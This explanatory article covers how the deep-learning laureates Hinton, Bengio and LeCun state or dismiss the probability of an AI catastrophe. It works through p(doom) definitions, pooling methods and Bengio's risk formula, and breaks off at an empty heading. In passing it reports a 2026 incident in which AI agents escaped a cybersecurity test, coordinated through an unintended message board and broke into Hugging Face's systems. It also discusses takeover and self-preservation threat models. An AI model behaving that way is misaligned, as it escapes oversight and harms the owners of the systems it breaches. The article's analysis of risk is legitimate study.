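# How Turing Award winners in deep learning disagree about stating the probability of an AI catastrophe

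## Who the laureates are and what the probability refers to

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI). They publicly disagree about whether AI might wipe out humanity or take away people's control over their own future. Hinton and Bengio have given percentages for the probability of such a catastrophe, while LeCun dismisses the danger. People in the field call such a percentage a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom".

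### The award and the three careers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) set up the Turing Award in 1966. It comes with US$1 million from Google, according to Synced's *Hinton, LeCun & Bengio Named 2018 ACM Turing Award Laureates* (2019). Bengio described it as the Nobel Prize of computing in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'*. The citation for the 2018 award to Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, given in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), honours "breakthroughs that have made deep neural networks a critical component of computing".

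A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers, with numerical weights on the connections between them. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. A deep network has many layers. When Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, the idea was in disrepute, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM. Three years earlier, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book on perceptrons, an early attempt at such networks. Hinton later helped develop backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and so how to change that weight. LeCun built convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole image. Bengio and his colleagues trained networks to represent words as lists of numbers, an idea that today's language models still use.

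None of this work concerned forecasting. The prize makes it hard to dismiss any of the three as ignorant of the technology, but it doesn't show that any of them can predict its effects on the world.

All three have taken new roles since ACM (2019) announced the award. Hinton, professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, was then a vice president at Google. He left in 2023, warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, founded LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI systems. LeCun, a professor at New York University, was then chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta. He left the company in November 2025 after 12 years, over disagreements with Mark Zuckerberg about the direction of AI, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun's Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026).

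LeCun then founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) in Paris and became its executive chairman. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reported that the company raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation. AMI Labs works on "world models", systems that learn from cameras and other sensors to predict the results of actions. LeCun thinks large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will not reach human-level intelligence without new ideas.

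LeCun's company gains if investors think current systems are limited, and Bengio's organisation gains if donors think the danger is serious. These interests are equally good reasons to check LeCun's and Bengio's arguments closely. Hinton is no longer a company employee.

### From a forum comment to the newspapers

The expression "p(doom)" apparently goes back to a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum for the rationalist community, which tries to reason better using probability theory and took up the risks of AI early. The commenter, a programmer named Tim Tyler, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that predictions of disaster attract attention. He was writing about the end of the world in general, and his examples were the astronomer Martin Rees and the politician Al Gore.

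According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term "P(doom)" was an inside joke among rationalists and AI researchers for more than a decade. It spread more widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March and Hinton left Google in the spring. By 7 July, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits was describing months of "P(doom)" predictions from executives and safety researchers in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* (2023). A week later ABC News published a feature on the term, *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), and in December Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described it as "sweeping the tech world".

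These readers were given different definitions of doom. ABC News defined it as AI turning on humanity, either of its own volition or because somebody deploys it against people. Business Insider defined it as AI destroying humanity. In September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic had publicly warned of extinction, the Axios explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

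Philosophers and safety researchers usually speak of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's power over its future. On that reading, p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. This would include a future in which everyone lives comfortably under machines that nobody can ever overrule, but not a terrible war from which humanity recovers.

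### What kind of number it is

Some probabilities come from counting. Cosmos Institute gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who went through parish death records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Nobody can calculate p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, this way, because there is no record of past civilisations that built advanced AI.

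A p(doom) is a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, whether or not it is based on data or a model. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* uses the example of a sports match. Someone who thinks a team has a 20% chance of winning should be willing to bet against it at 4 to 1, even if the two sides have never met. The explainer also gives the main reason for using numbers, which is that words can hide disagreement. One person who is "optimistic" about AI may mean that p(doom) is below 1%, while another may mean that it is below 20%.

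Subjective probabilities like these also fluctuate. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who has published some of the most careful figures, said he might answer the same question with 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. He asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

### Why two figures may not be comparable

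In a 2024 LessWrong essay, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King complained that people who use the term talk past each other because it covers a dozen or so different probabilities. These probabilities differ in the event they refer to, the period they cover, what they are conditional on, and how much the speaker has deferred to other people.

People who agree about the risks of AI can give different values for p(doom) because they have different events in mind. Suppose two colleagues both think there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a further 25% chance that AI systems take over permanently but leave people alive. When a journalist asks each for a p(doom), one takes it to mean extinction and answers 5%, while the other takes it to mean existential catastrophe, which covers both outcomes, and answers 30%. The journalist then mistakenly reports a sixfold disagreement.

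Christiano's 2023 list shows how much one person's probabilities can differ depending on the outcome. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, the probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built at 20%, and the probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time at 46%. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* divides the 46% into 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other ways of going wrong, such as a permanent dystopia. Business Insider reported his view as a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes over *and* kills most humans, which fits the 11% on his list for that outcome. A reader who saw only the 10% to 20% or the 46%, without the outcome it referred to, could not tell that both came from one set of beliefs.

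A lower p(doom) can include a larger share of deadly outcomes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% in 2025 and put extinction by 2050 at no less than 9%, so extinction within 25 years makes up at least three quarters of his figure. Futures in which most people die soon after powerful AI arrives make up less than half of Christiano's 46%.

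*Taboo P(doom)* points out that extinction and loss of control may also call for different preventive measures. A commenter there noted that some people hear "the probability that we are doomed", as if the question were whether disaster is already inevitable, when the speaker usually means only that it may happen. Tyler's original sense, doom from any cause, is also still in some use. King conceded in the discussion under his essay that one person might give a high figure because they fear bioterrorism, and a listener might take it as a statement about AI.

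The probability of a catastrophe depends on the period it covers. Someone who puts the risk at a steady 0.5% a year would put it at about 5% over ten years and about 39% over a century, and could give either figure to an interviewer who doesn't specify the period. King's list includes AI killing everyone within 5 to 10 years and within 80 to 200 years, and he mentions that the podcaster Lex Fridman seems to mean at any time in the future.

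**The condition.** A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Much of the argument about AI concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Take a researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do, and who ignores every other route to catastrophe. Then

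P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe given superintelligence) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

She can tell one interviewer 20% and another, who asks what happens "if we build it", 40%, without changing her mind.

People can also give the same low figure for different reasons. One person may doubt that LLMs lead to anything like superintelligence, while another may expect superintelligence soon and think it will be easy to make safe. Both could report 2%, but evidence such as a large jump in capabilities might change one person's estimate and not the other's.

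The probability also depends on what people do about the risk. Christiano gave 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, assuming people will try to prevent it, and a figure nearer 50% if nobody made any effort. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* objected that a bare p(doom) sounds like a constant of physics, when effective global regulation might lower it a great deal. A speaker who gives a high figure may intend it as a warning about what happens if nothing changes, rather than as a prediction.

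An **independent impression** is the probability a person would estimate from their own reasoning alone. An **all-things-considered estimate** is the probability they reach after also giving weight to others' opinions. (King calls these the "inside view" and "ultimate" probabilities.) For example, an engineer's own reasoning might lead her to 60%, while several colleagues who are at least as able as she is say 5%. She cannot find their mistake and accepts that she may be the one who is wrong, so she settles on 20%. She could honestly answer "what is your p(doom)?" with either 60% or 20%.

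The 20% is the better guide to how she would bet or vote, while the 60% better reflects how much her own arguments persuade her. The 60% is also more useful for pooling the views of many experts, because if ten researchers have each moved towards the others' published figures, their final answers will cluster and look like ten pieces of evidence when there may be only two or three.

### How large the risk is, and whether to put a number on it

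Even with all four points settled, some people may be arguing about how large the risk is while others argue about whether anyone can usefully give it a number. A person can answer either question without answering the other.

King wants to slow AI down before it kills everyone, but he avoids the term p(doom) entirely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known believer in extinction by AI, also objects to the term, in remarks that prompted the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. People can also give a number without feeling alarmed. The Business Insider columnist offered a personal p(doom) of "maybe 0.05", which could mean 5% or, because the same column describes p(doom) as a score out of 100, 0.05%. An engineer who expects AI to remain an ordinary tool may think any percentage is pointless, even a low one.

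Confusing the two questions leads to bad arguments. King describes online enthusiasts for faster AI development who answer a high p(doom) by calling it a made-up, meaningless number. If they are right, nobody has measured the risk, but that doesn't show the risk is small, because "close to zero" is also an estimate and needs its own support. Likewise, stating a probability of 20% does not show that the figure has any basis.

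Hinton and LeCun both call estimates of the probability wild guesses, but they disagree about the danger. Hinton has put the probability at 10% to 20%, though Axios reports that he also told CNN that anybody who estimates such things is "just making a wild guess". LeCun has "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Axios reports that he too calls any guess a wild one, while also saying that doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Bengio estimated about 20% in 2023, but his case for acting on the risk does not depend on that figure being exact.

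## Geoffrey Hinton's percentage and what he means by it

Since 2024 Hinton has usually put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, though he has given that range for several events and periods. He has also said that he personally puts the risk above 50%. He reaches the lower range after taking account of people who are less worried.

### His statements since 2023

At first Hinton avoided giving a number. In March 2023, shortly before Hinton left Google, the CBS journalist Brook Silva-Braga asked him about the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity". Hinton laughed and said they were between "naught percent and 100 percent". He called it "not inconceivable" and added, "That's all I'll say."

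News articles often repeated "not inconceivable" without the rest, so a forum user posted the whole exchange as *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*. Hinton had just said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous lethal weapons right away if he had them. He then said that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't wipe out humanity, but that the political system "needs everybody to be sensible". He seems to have been thinking at least partly of people misusing AI. The forum user concluded that Hinton's credence might be below 1% or above 10%, and that he might have had a figure in mind that he didn't want to state on the record.

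Hinton's remarks in June 2024 make that last guess seem more likely. At a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, he said he actually thought the risk of "the existential threat" was more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he thought a plausible figure was "sort of 10 to 20%".

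In December 2024, BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his earlier estimate of a one in ten chance of disaster. "Not really, 10 to 20," he replied. This time he was giving the percentage chance of human extinction within 30 years.

In April 2025, Hinton used the same range for a different event, in which AI systems become much smarter than people and take control. Nolan (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reported this from another CBS interview. Hinton thought the probability was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and claimed that "pretty much all the experts can agree on that", though LeCun does not. His own figure was "sort of 10% to 20%", which he called a "wild guess", and he mentioned no period. The journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed him in July 2025, and the summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating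 alien beings?* (2025) gives a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, in the summariser's words, which may not be Hinton's.

Hinton's best-known statement of 2026 came in an interview broadcast on 9 September by the BBC's *Newsnight*, when Victoria Derbyshire asked whether he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at "greater than 10%". NDTV Profit reported that the interview followed comments by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic the day before and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to NDTV, Hinton said it would be "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1%, and added, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

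Both the 10% and the decade came from the question. Accepting a figure someone else suggests is a weaker commitment than volunteering one, and Hinton might have accepted 8% or 15% just as readily. He also didn't endorse "greater than" 10%. NDTV reported that he called a prediction of "more than a 10% chance" not unreasonable, but the words it quoted from him apply only to 10%.

Later that month he told NDTV that the risk of catastrophic harm was 10% to 20%. NDTV Profit reported that he described this as more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate. In the autumn he told Channel 4 News there was a "significant chance" that superintelligent AI would turn against humanity, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*. This Bulgarian report of the interview quotes no percentage.

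| Date | Occasion | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | AI wipes out humanity | None | Between 0% and 100% |
| June 2024 | METR | "The existential threat" | None | Over 50% on his own view; 10% to 20% counting others' opinions |
| December 2024 | BBC *Today* | Human extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% |
| April 2025 | CBS | AI takes control | None | 10% to 20% |
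| July 2025 | Interview with Thompson | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20%, in a summary |
| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| September 2026 | NDTV | Catastrophic harm | None | 10% to 20% |
| Autumn 2026 | Channel 4 News | AI turns against humanity | None | "Significant chance" |

Hinton has given 10% to 20% for an AI takeover and the same range for human extinction. Taken literally, this is odd, because AI could take over and leave people alive, so a takeover should be more likely than a takeover that kills everyone. The figures would make sense if he thought nearly every takeover ended in extinction, or if the range was wide enough to hide the difference. It seems most likely, though, that he wasn't separating the two outcomes. He appears to have one rough range for "AI goes terribly wrong", which he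 gives whatever the interviewer calls it. Christiano, by contrast, gave a separate probability for each outcome.

### Why he thinks the danger is serious

Hinton told an audience in Vienna in October 2026 that journalists liked the story that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks, and joked that he had also simply wanted to retire. But he did become quite frightened of AI the year he left, according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*. Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he regarded as a test of real understanding. He also realised that AI systems can exchange information far better than people can, because identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then share the changes to their weights, whereas people have to explain things in words. He began to suspect that AI was a much better form of intelligence and could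 replace humans.

Intelligence alone wouldn't make such a system dangerous. Hinton worries that companies train AI to pursue its goals with more and more determination, and that a system like that may come to see people as an obstacle. He told Channel 4 News that it could then easily get rid of us. On *Newsnight* he said it wouldn't need to act in the physical world, because it could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people". It could also design viruses or carry out cyberattacks. So he thinks the task is to build AI that doesn't want to harm people.

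Hinton doubts that current methods do this. Companies first train a model on almost everything, including writing by and about psychopaths, and then use people's ratings of its answers to suppress the bad tendencies. In Vienna he compared this with covering a rusty car in nice paint. He would rather teach a model good behaviour first and show it bad behaviour only once the model can recognise that behaviour as bad.

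Hinton also expects advanced AI sooner than he once did. He had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years until shortly before March 2023, when he thought it might take 20 years or less. In April 2025 he said ten years or less, and in October 2026 he called ten years a good estimate for superintelligence, which is a more demanding target.

Hinton sees the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that the danger is real. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They communicated through a message board that nobody had intended for that purpose. Hinton said of things that people had dismissed as science fiction a few years earlier, "And it's all happened" (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). The attack shows that agents can coordinate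 and escape restrictions without anyone asking them to, but not that a more capable system would try to seize power or kill people. Some critics accuse those who read it this way of attributing human traits to software that follows instructions.

Hinton's reasons explain why he takes the risk seriously, but not why he puts it at 10% to 20% in particular. Someone could accept all of them and still settle on 60%, or on 5% if they expect companies to fix the training problem in time.

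### His own view and his public figure

The figure above 50% is Hinton's independent impression. His public range of 10% to 20% is his all-things-considered estimate, so it already gives weight to people who disagree with him. Anyone who lowers that range because other experts are less worried is correcting for their disagreement a second time.

This mistake can be large. LeCun is often reported as putting the probability at 0.01%. A journalist who wants a balanced figure might average that with 15%, the middle of Hinton's public range, and get about 7.5%. Using 50%, the low end of Hinton's own estimate, would give about 25%. The journalist's figure is lower because it counts the views of less worried people twice, once in Hinton's adjustment and again in the average.

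Writers who want to stress the danger tend to cite the higher figure. One example is the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everybody. Its page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Hinton's remark that the risk is more than 50% but leaves out the 10% to 20% that followed. Another page, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, at least labels the higher figure his "independent personal assessment". The quotation is accurate, but a reader who sees only the higher figure won't know that Hinton thought a lower one was more plausible after taking everybody's opinion into account.

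Hinton's remark is too short to show clearly what he meant by "I don't say that." He may have lowered his estimate because he thought the people who disagreed with him might be right, in which case he would bet and vote as someone who believed the risk was 10% to 20%. Or he may still have believed that the risk was over 50% and given the lower range because it was easier to defend in public. "I actually think" suggests that he still held the higher view, while "plausible" suggests that he found the lower one more reasonable.

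He also didn't explain how he combined the opinions. The following calculation is an illustration, not his method, and it shows how much depends on this. Take two people, one who says 50% and one who says 0.01%. The obvious way to pool them is the simple mean:

(50% + 0.01%) / 2 ≈ 25%.

Another common way to combine probabilities is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 50% has odds of 1 and a probability of 0.01% has odds of about 0.0001. The natural logarithms of these odds are 0 and about −9.21, which average to about −4.61. That corresponds to odds of about 0.01, or a probability of about 1%.

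So two reasonable methods combine the same two opinions into 25% and 1%. They differ because the second person's confidence barely affects the simple mean. If that person had said 0.001% instead, the simple mean would still be 25%, but the mean of the log-odds would drop to about 0.3%. That sensitivity can be useful when good evidence supports a tiny probability, but it is a nuisance here because nobody can tell a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

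The average also depends on whose opinions are included. Adding Bengio's 20% to the original pair lowers the simple mean slightly, to about 23%, and raises the log-odds mean to almost 3%. Hinton spoke of "everybody I know", which, given his position, includes many leading researchers, but these are his acquaintances rather than a sample of the field.

Neither method gives 10% to 20% with equal weights. To reach that range from this pair using simple means, Hinton would have to give his own view 20% to 40% of the weight, which would be very low for someone with his record. Using log-odds, he would have to give it 76% to 85%, which would be rather high. Nobody can tell from the published range how far he deferred to others, because saying that an estimate "takes other people into account" does not determine what the estimate should be.

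### The same percentage over a shorter period

Hinton's December 2024 estimate covered 30 years, while the figure he accepted on *Newsnight* covered ten. Reporting both as 10%, without the time periods, could make it seem that his opinion hadn't changed.

A second illustration, again not Hinton's own calculation, assumes that the risk is the same every year. If *r* is the yearly risk, the probability of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A 10% risk over 30 years gives (1 − *r*)³⁰ = 0.9, so *r* is about 0.35%. A 10% risk over ten years gives (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05%. The yearly risk is about three times as high in the second case, although the stated risk is 10% in both. At the higher yearly rate, the risk over 30 years would be about 27%.

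This doesn't show that Hinton became three times as worried. In 2024 he gave a range, and its upper end, 20% over 30 years, works out at about 0.74% a year. A rise from 0.74% to 1.05% is only about 40%. Derbyshire, not Hinton, chose the ten-year period on *Newsnight*.

The assumption of a constant yearly risk is also doubtful. Hinton expects the main danger to come from systems smarter than people, which don't yet exist. If somebody builds them within ten years and people soon find out whether they can live with them safely, most of the risk might fall in that decade. Someone could then put the risk at 10% over ten years and only slightly higher over 30. In November 2026 Hinton did say that humanity would know within the next decade, perhaps sooner, whether it could manage the risks of AI, according to iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*.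 But if he expects superintelligence in about ten years and it takes a while to become dangerous, much of the risk comes after the period Derbyshire asked about. In that case 10% within a decade would be a much more alarming estimate than 10% within 30 years.

### The bus comparison

Hinton explained most clearly what the number is for in a *Guardian* interview published on 13 October 2026. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had called his figure "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting anything specific but, according to Common Dreams, trying to convey "a really serious possibility". He compared AI with a bus that people wouldn't get on if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," he said. He then said that we don't know how serious the risk is, only that it is serious,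 according to Infobae's *El 'padrino de la IA' advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026).

The comparison is a good answer to the idea that 10% is a small number. People often correctly take 10% to mean "probably won't happen", but then wrongly conclude that they can stop worrying. The comparison also shows why Hinton isn't much bothered about precision. A passenger would refuse to board whether the chance of a crash was 10% or 20%, so she has no reason to wait for a better estimate.

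People often survive bus crashes, and investigators learn from the crashes how to make buses safer. AI is worse in this respect, because if it takes over, Hinton told the *Guardian*, "you don't get a second chance".

But the comparison leaves out what people would lose by staying off. A passenger who refuses to board loses little, because she can usually wait for the next bus. Hinton himself expects AI to bring large benefits in medicine and education, and someone who is seriously ill might accept a considerable risk for a cure. A passenger also decides only for herself, whereas a few companies and governments are deciding about AI for everyone. This second difference strengthens Hinton's case for regulation, but it means the comparison can't show how much risk a society should accept or how much progress it should give up.

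Hinton wants companies to slow down and governments to check potentially dangerous chatbots before release, as they do with medicines. He isn't asking people to give up AI. His proposals are easier to justify than that because less would be lost, so they would be worthwhile at a much lower probability of catastrophe.

The comparison also assumes the passenger has good reason to believe the 10%. Bus companies have accident records, and a mechanic can examine a particular bus. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning that AI could* (2026) reports Hinton's answer to Huang on CNN, which was that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before. This is a fair reply to somebody who claims to know the risk is practically zero. It also applies to Hinton's 10%, although he, unlike Huang, calls his figure a guess.

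### Estimate or alarm

If Hinton gives a number to say that the risk is serious, people may wonder whether he believes it or chose it for its effect. He has described himself as a messenger more than a forecaster. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen … I'm just sounding the alarm," he said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*. He told the makers of a 2026 documentary that he felt a duty to speak and had to risk his whole reputation on it.

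An estimate can be both sincere and meant to alarm, but only if the speaker would have given a different number had they believed something different. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation carries a 10% to 20% risk of death is reporting what she believes, and she also wants him to think hard before agreeing. He takes the warning seriously because he assumes she would have said 1% if she had believed 1%. If he found out that she had picked the number to frighten him, it would tell him nothing about the operation, and he would probably trust her less the next time.

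Some of what Hinton has said suggests that he passes this test. If he only wanted to frighten people, he could have used the figure above 50% that he had said was his own view, but he has mostly used a much lower one. He also calls 1% very foolish, even though it would be enough for the bus comparison. (A commuter who took 500 rides a year with a 1% chance of a crash on each would almost certainly crash within the year.) He would have no reason to reject 1% if he were using the number only to say "this is serious", so he seems to think that 1% is wrong.

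He has also used the figure to reassure people. In Vienna he complained that people portray him as a "doomer". He described himself as one of the reasonable people between deniers, who put the probability of extinction at zero, and prophets of doom, who put it at 99%. He said the figure means that the possibility is serious, but also that we will probably be fine if we do the right thing. He similarly told METR that we have a good chance of surviving. It is unclear whether an 80% to 90% chance of survival is his estimate of what will actually happen, allowing for foolish decisions, or assumes that governments and companies act sensibly. If it assumes they do, the risk on the present course would be higher than 10% to 20%.

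The main reason for doubt is that his range has barely moved. He gave 10% to 20% in June 2024 and again in September 2026. In between, he said that AI had developed even faster than he expected, and he saw agents do things he regarded as a stark warning. Many researchers also joined him in warning about the dangers of AI during September 2026. An estimate based partly on other people's opinions should rise when those people become more worried, unless something else lowers it. Good news may have offset the bad, or the range may be wide enough to contain a real change. Or he may now repeat the range out of habit, because interviewers expect it.

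For these reasons his figure is best read as a sincere but very coarse judgement that a catastrophe is much likelier than 1% but far from certain. It can't support finer conclusions, such as that he is twice as worried as somebody who says 8%, or that his opinion has stayed the same since 2024.

Hinton has also made a forecast that people can check much sooner. He compared the Hugging Face attack with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown at an American nuclear power station that harmed few people if any. He told Channel 4 News that an AI Chernobyl was still to come and might bring people to their senses. iefimerida reports that he thinks it could happen by 2027. He hasn't said how bad an event would have to be to count. If nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2027, that would be some evidence that he expects disasters too soon, but little evidence about whether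 10% to 20% was a reasonable figure for the end of humanity.

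## Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20% and his case that no exact figure is needed

Bengio put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 20% in July 2023 and, unlike Hinton, gave the estimates behind it. Since then he has mostly argued that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. If he is right, he can make his case without defending the 20%, but he still has to show that the probability isn't far below 1% and that the measures he wants would reduce it.

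### The 2023 interview

Bengio told *Background Briefing*, a programme of the Australian broadcaster ABC, that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." *P(Doom)*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, reproduces the passage and lets people bet on the next figure he gives.

Bengio based his estimate partly on a 50% probability that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50% probability that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale. He called the chances of holding off such attacks "good, but it's not 100 per cent", then said "maybe 50 per cent".

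The product would be 12.5% if the middle input were exactly 50% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and 25% if it were 100%. Bengio's 20% falls between these and corresponds to a middle input of 80%, since 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. He may not have had 80% in mind, but his answer is consistent with his inputs.

The 20% covers a broader range of outcomes than a p(doom) in the sense of existential catastrophe. Three weeks earlier, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) had counted both the deaths of a large fraction of humanity and severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic. People might recover from some of those outcomes, so his probability of an existential catastrophe could have been lower than 20%.

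However, his first input covers only AI that arrives within ten years. If human-level AI is certain to arrive eventually and the other inputs stay the same, the risk is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Bengio might reject that figure, because he thinks a longer wait would give people more time to prepare. Still, his 20% probably understates the chance he gave in 2023 of AI ever causing a catastrophe.

### The four-part scheme

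In the FAQ, Bengio suggested estimating the probabilities of four better-defined statements instead of trying to predict catastrophe directly. All four assume that society and its regulations don't change in any relevant way.

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford. By "superhuman" he meant that it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks.
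- **B:** Given A, somebody will intentionally tell such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- **C:** Given A, somebody will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, which means that it pursues harmful goals its users never intended. It might, for example, develop a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **D:** Given A, and given B or C or both, existing defences will protect humanity from catastrophe.

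PA is the probability of A, PB and PC are the probabilities of B and C given A, and PD is the probability that defences hold once somebody has misused a superhuman AI or made it misaligned. A catastrophe by this route needs A to happen, then B or C, and then a failure of the defences:

P = PA × P(B or C, given A) × (1 − PD).

This much follows from the definition of conditional probability. To work out the middle term, Bengio's formula also assumes that B and C are independent once A has happened, so that learning about one wouldn't change the probability of the other. The probability that neither happens is then (1 − PB) × (1 − PC), and the probability that at least one happens is

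1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC) = PB + PC − PB × PC.

The last term stops the formula from counting twice the cases in which both happen. The whole formula is therefore

P = PA × (PB + PC − PB × PC) × (1 − PD).

Take PA = 0.5, PB = 0.5, PC = 0.6 and PD = 0.5. The values for B and C are illustrations, because Bengio's interview with ABC gives only a combined estimate. They make the middle term 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.8, so

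P = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20.

Independence is doubtful, because wide access to a superhuman AI would make both deliberate misuse and careless instructions more likely. But the assumption doesn't matter much here. If B happened only in cases where C also happened, the middle term would be 0.6 and the risk 15%. If B and C overlapped as little as possible, the middle term would be 1 and the risk 25%.

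### Which inputs matter most

Now suppose somebody accepts all of these values except the last and is 90% confident that defences will hold. The risk is

P = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04.

This person gives 4% rather than Bengio's 20%. The two agree about how soon superhuman AI will arrive and how likely people are to misuse it or lose control of it, and disagree only about whether the rest of the world could then stop it.

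| View | PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Nobody deliberately misuses it | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Nobody makes it misaligned | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| It probably won't arrive within ten years | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Defences will probably hold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4% |
| It probably won't arrive, and defences will probably hold | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8% |

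Many arguments about AI risk concern whether a machine would ever want to preserve itself or dominate people. Even if it never would, the risk in this scheme falls only from 20% to 12.5%, because people could still misuse the machine on purpose. The date of arrival and the strength of the defences can each change the risk much more.

Bengio doubts the defences because societies developed them against other humans, and it isn't clear how well they would work against a stronger intelligence. He agrees that safe AI systems could help to fight dangerous ones. But he is most afraid that somebody will find a better algorithm that produces a large jump in intelligence, putting one system far ahead of all the others for a time. Its owners would then have "something like dynamite in their hands". People who expect several competing systems to advance at about the same pace have good reason to choose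 a higher PD than he does.

Bengio advised people who are unsure of the four values to calculate the product for a range of values, such as experts' answers to a poll, and then average the results. Averaging the values first can give a very different answer. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 90% chance that superhuman AI arrives, a 90% chance that somebody then misuses it or makes it misaligned, and a 90% chance that defences fail, while another says 10% each time. Multiplying each expert's answers gives risks of about 73% and 0.1%, which average to about 36%. Averaging their answers first gives 50% at each step and a product of only 12.5%. The results differ because the expert who gives a high probability at one step also gives high ones at the others, as real experts often do.

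The formula gives the risk if people carry on as they are. Bengio claimed that restricting access to superhuman AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. His claim is roughly right if each person with access has the same small chance of causing B or C, independently of the others. The middle term then drops from 80% to about 0.16%, and the overall risk from 20% to 0.04%. The claim is wrong if the danger comes from a fault in how the developer trained the system, because the few people who still had access would all be using the same faulty AI.

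### What he has said since 2023

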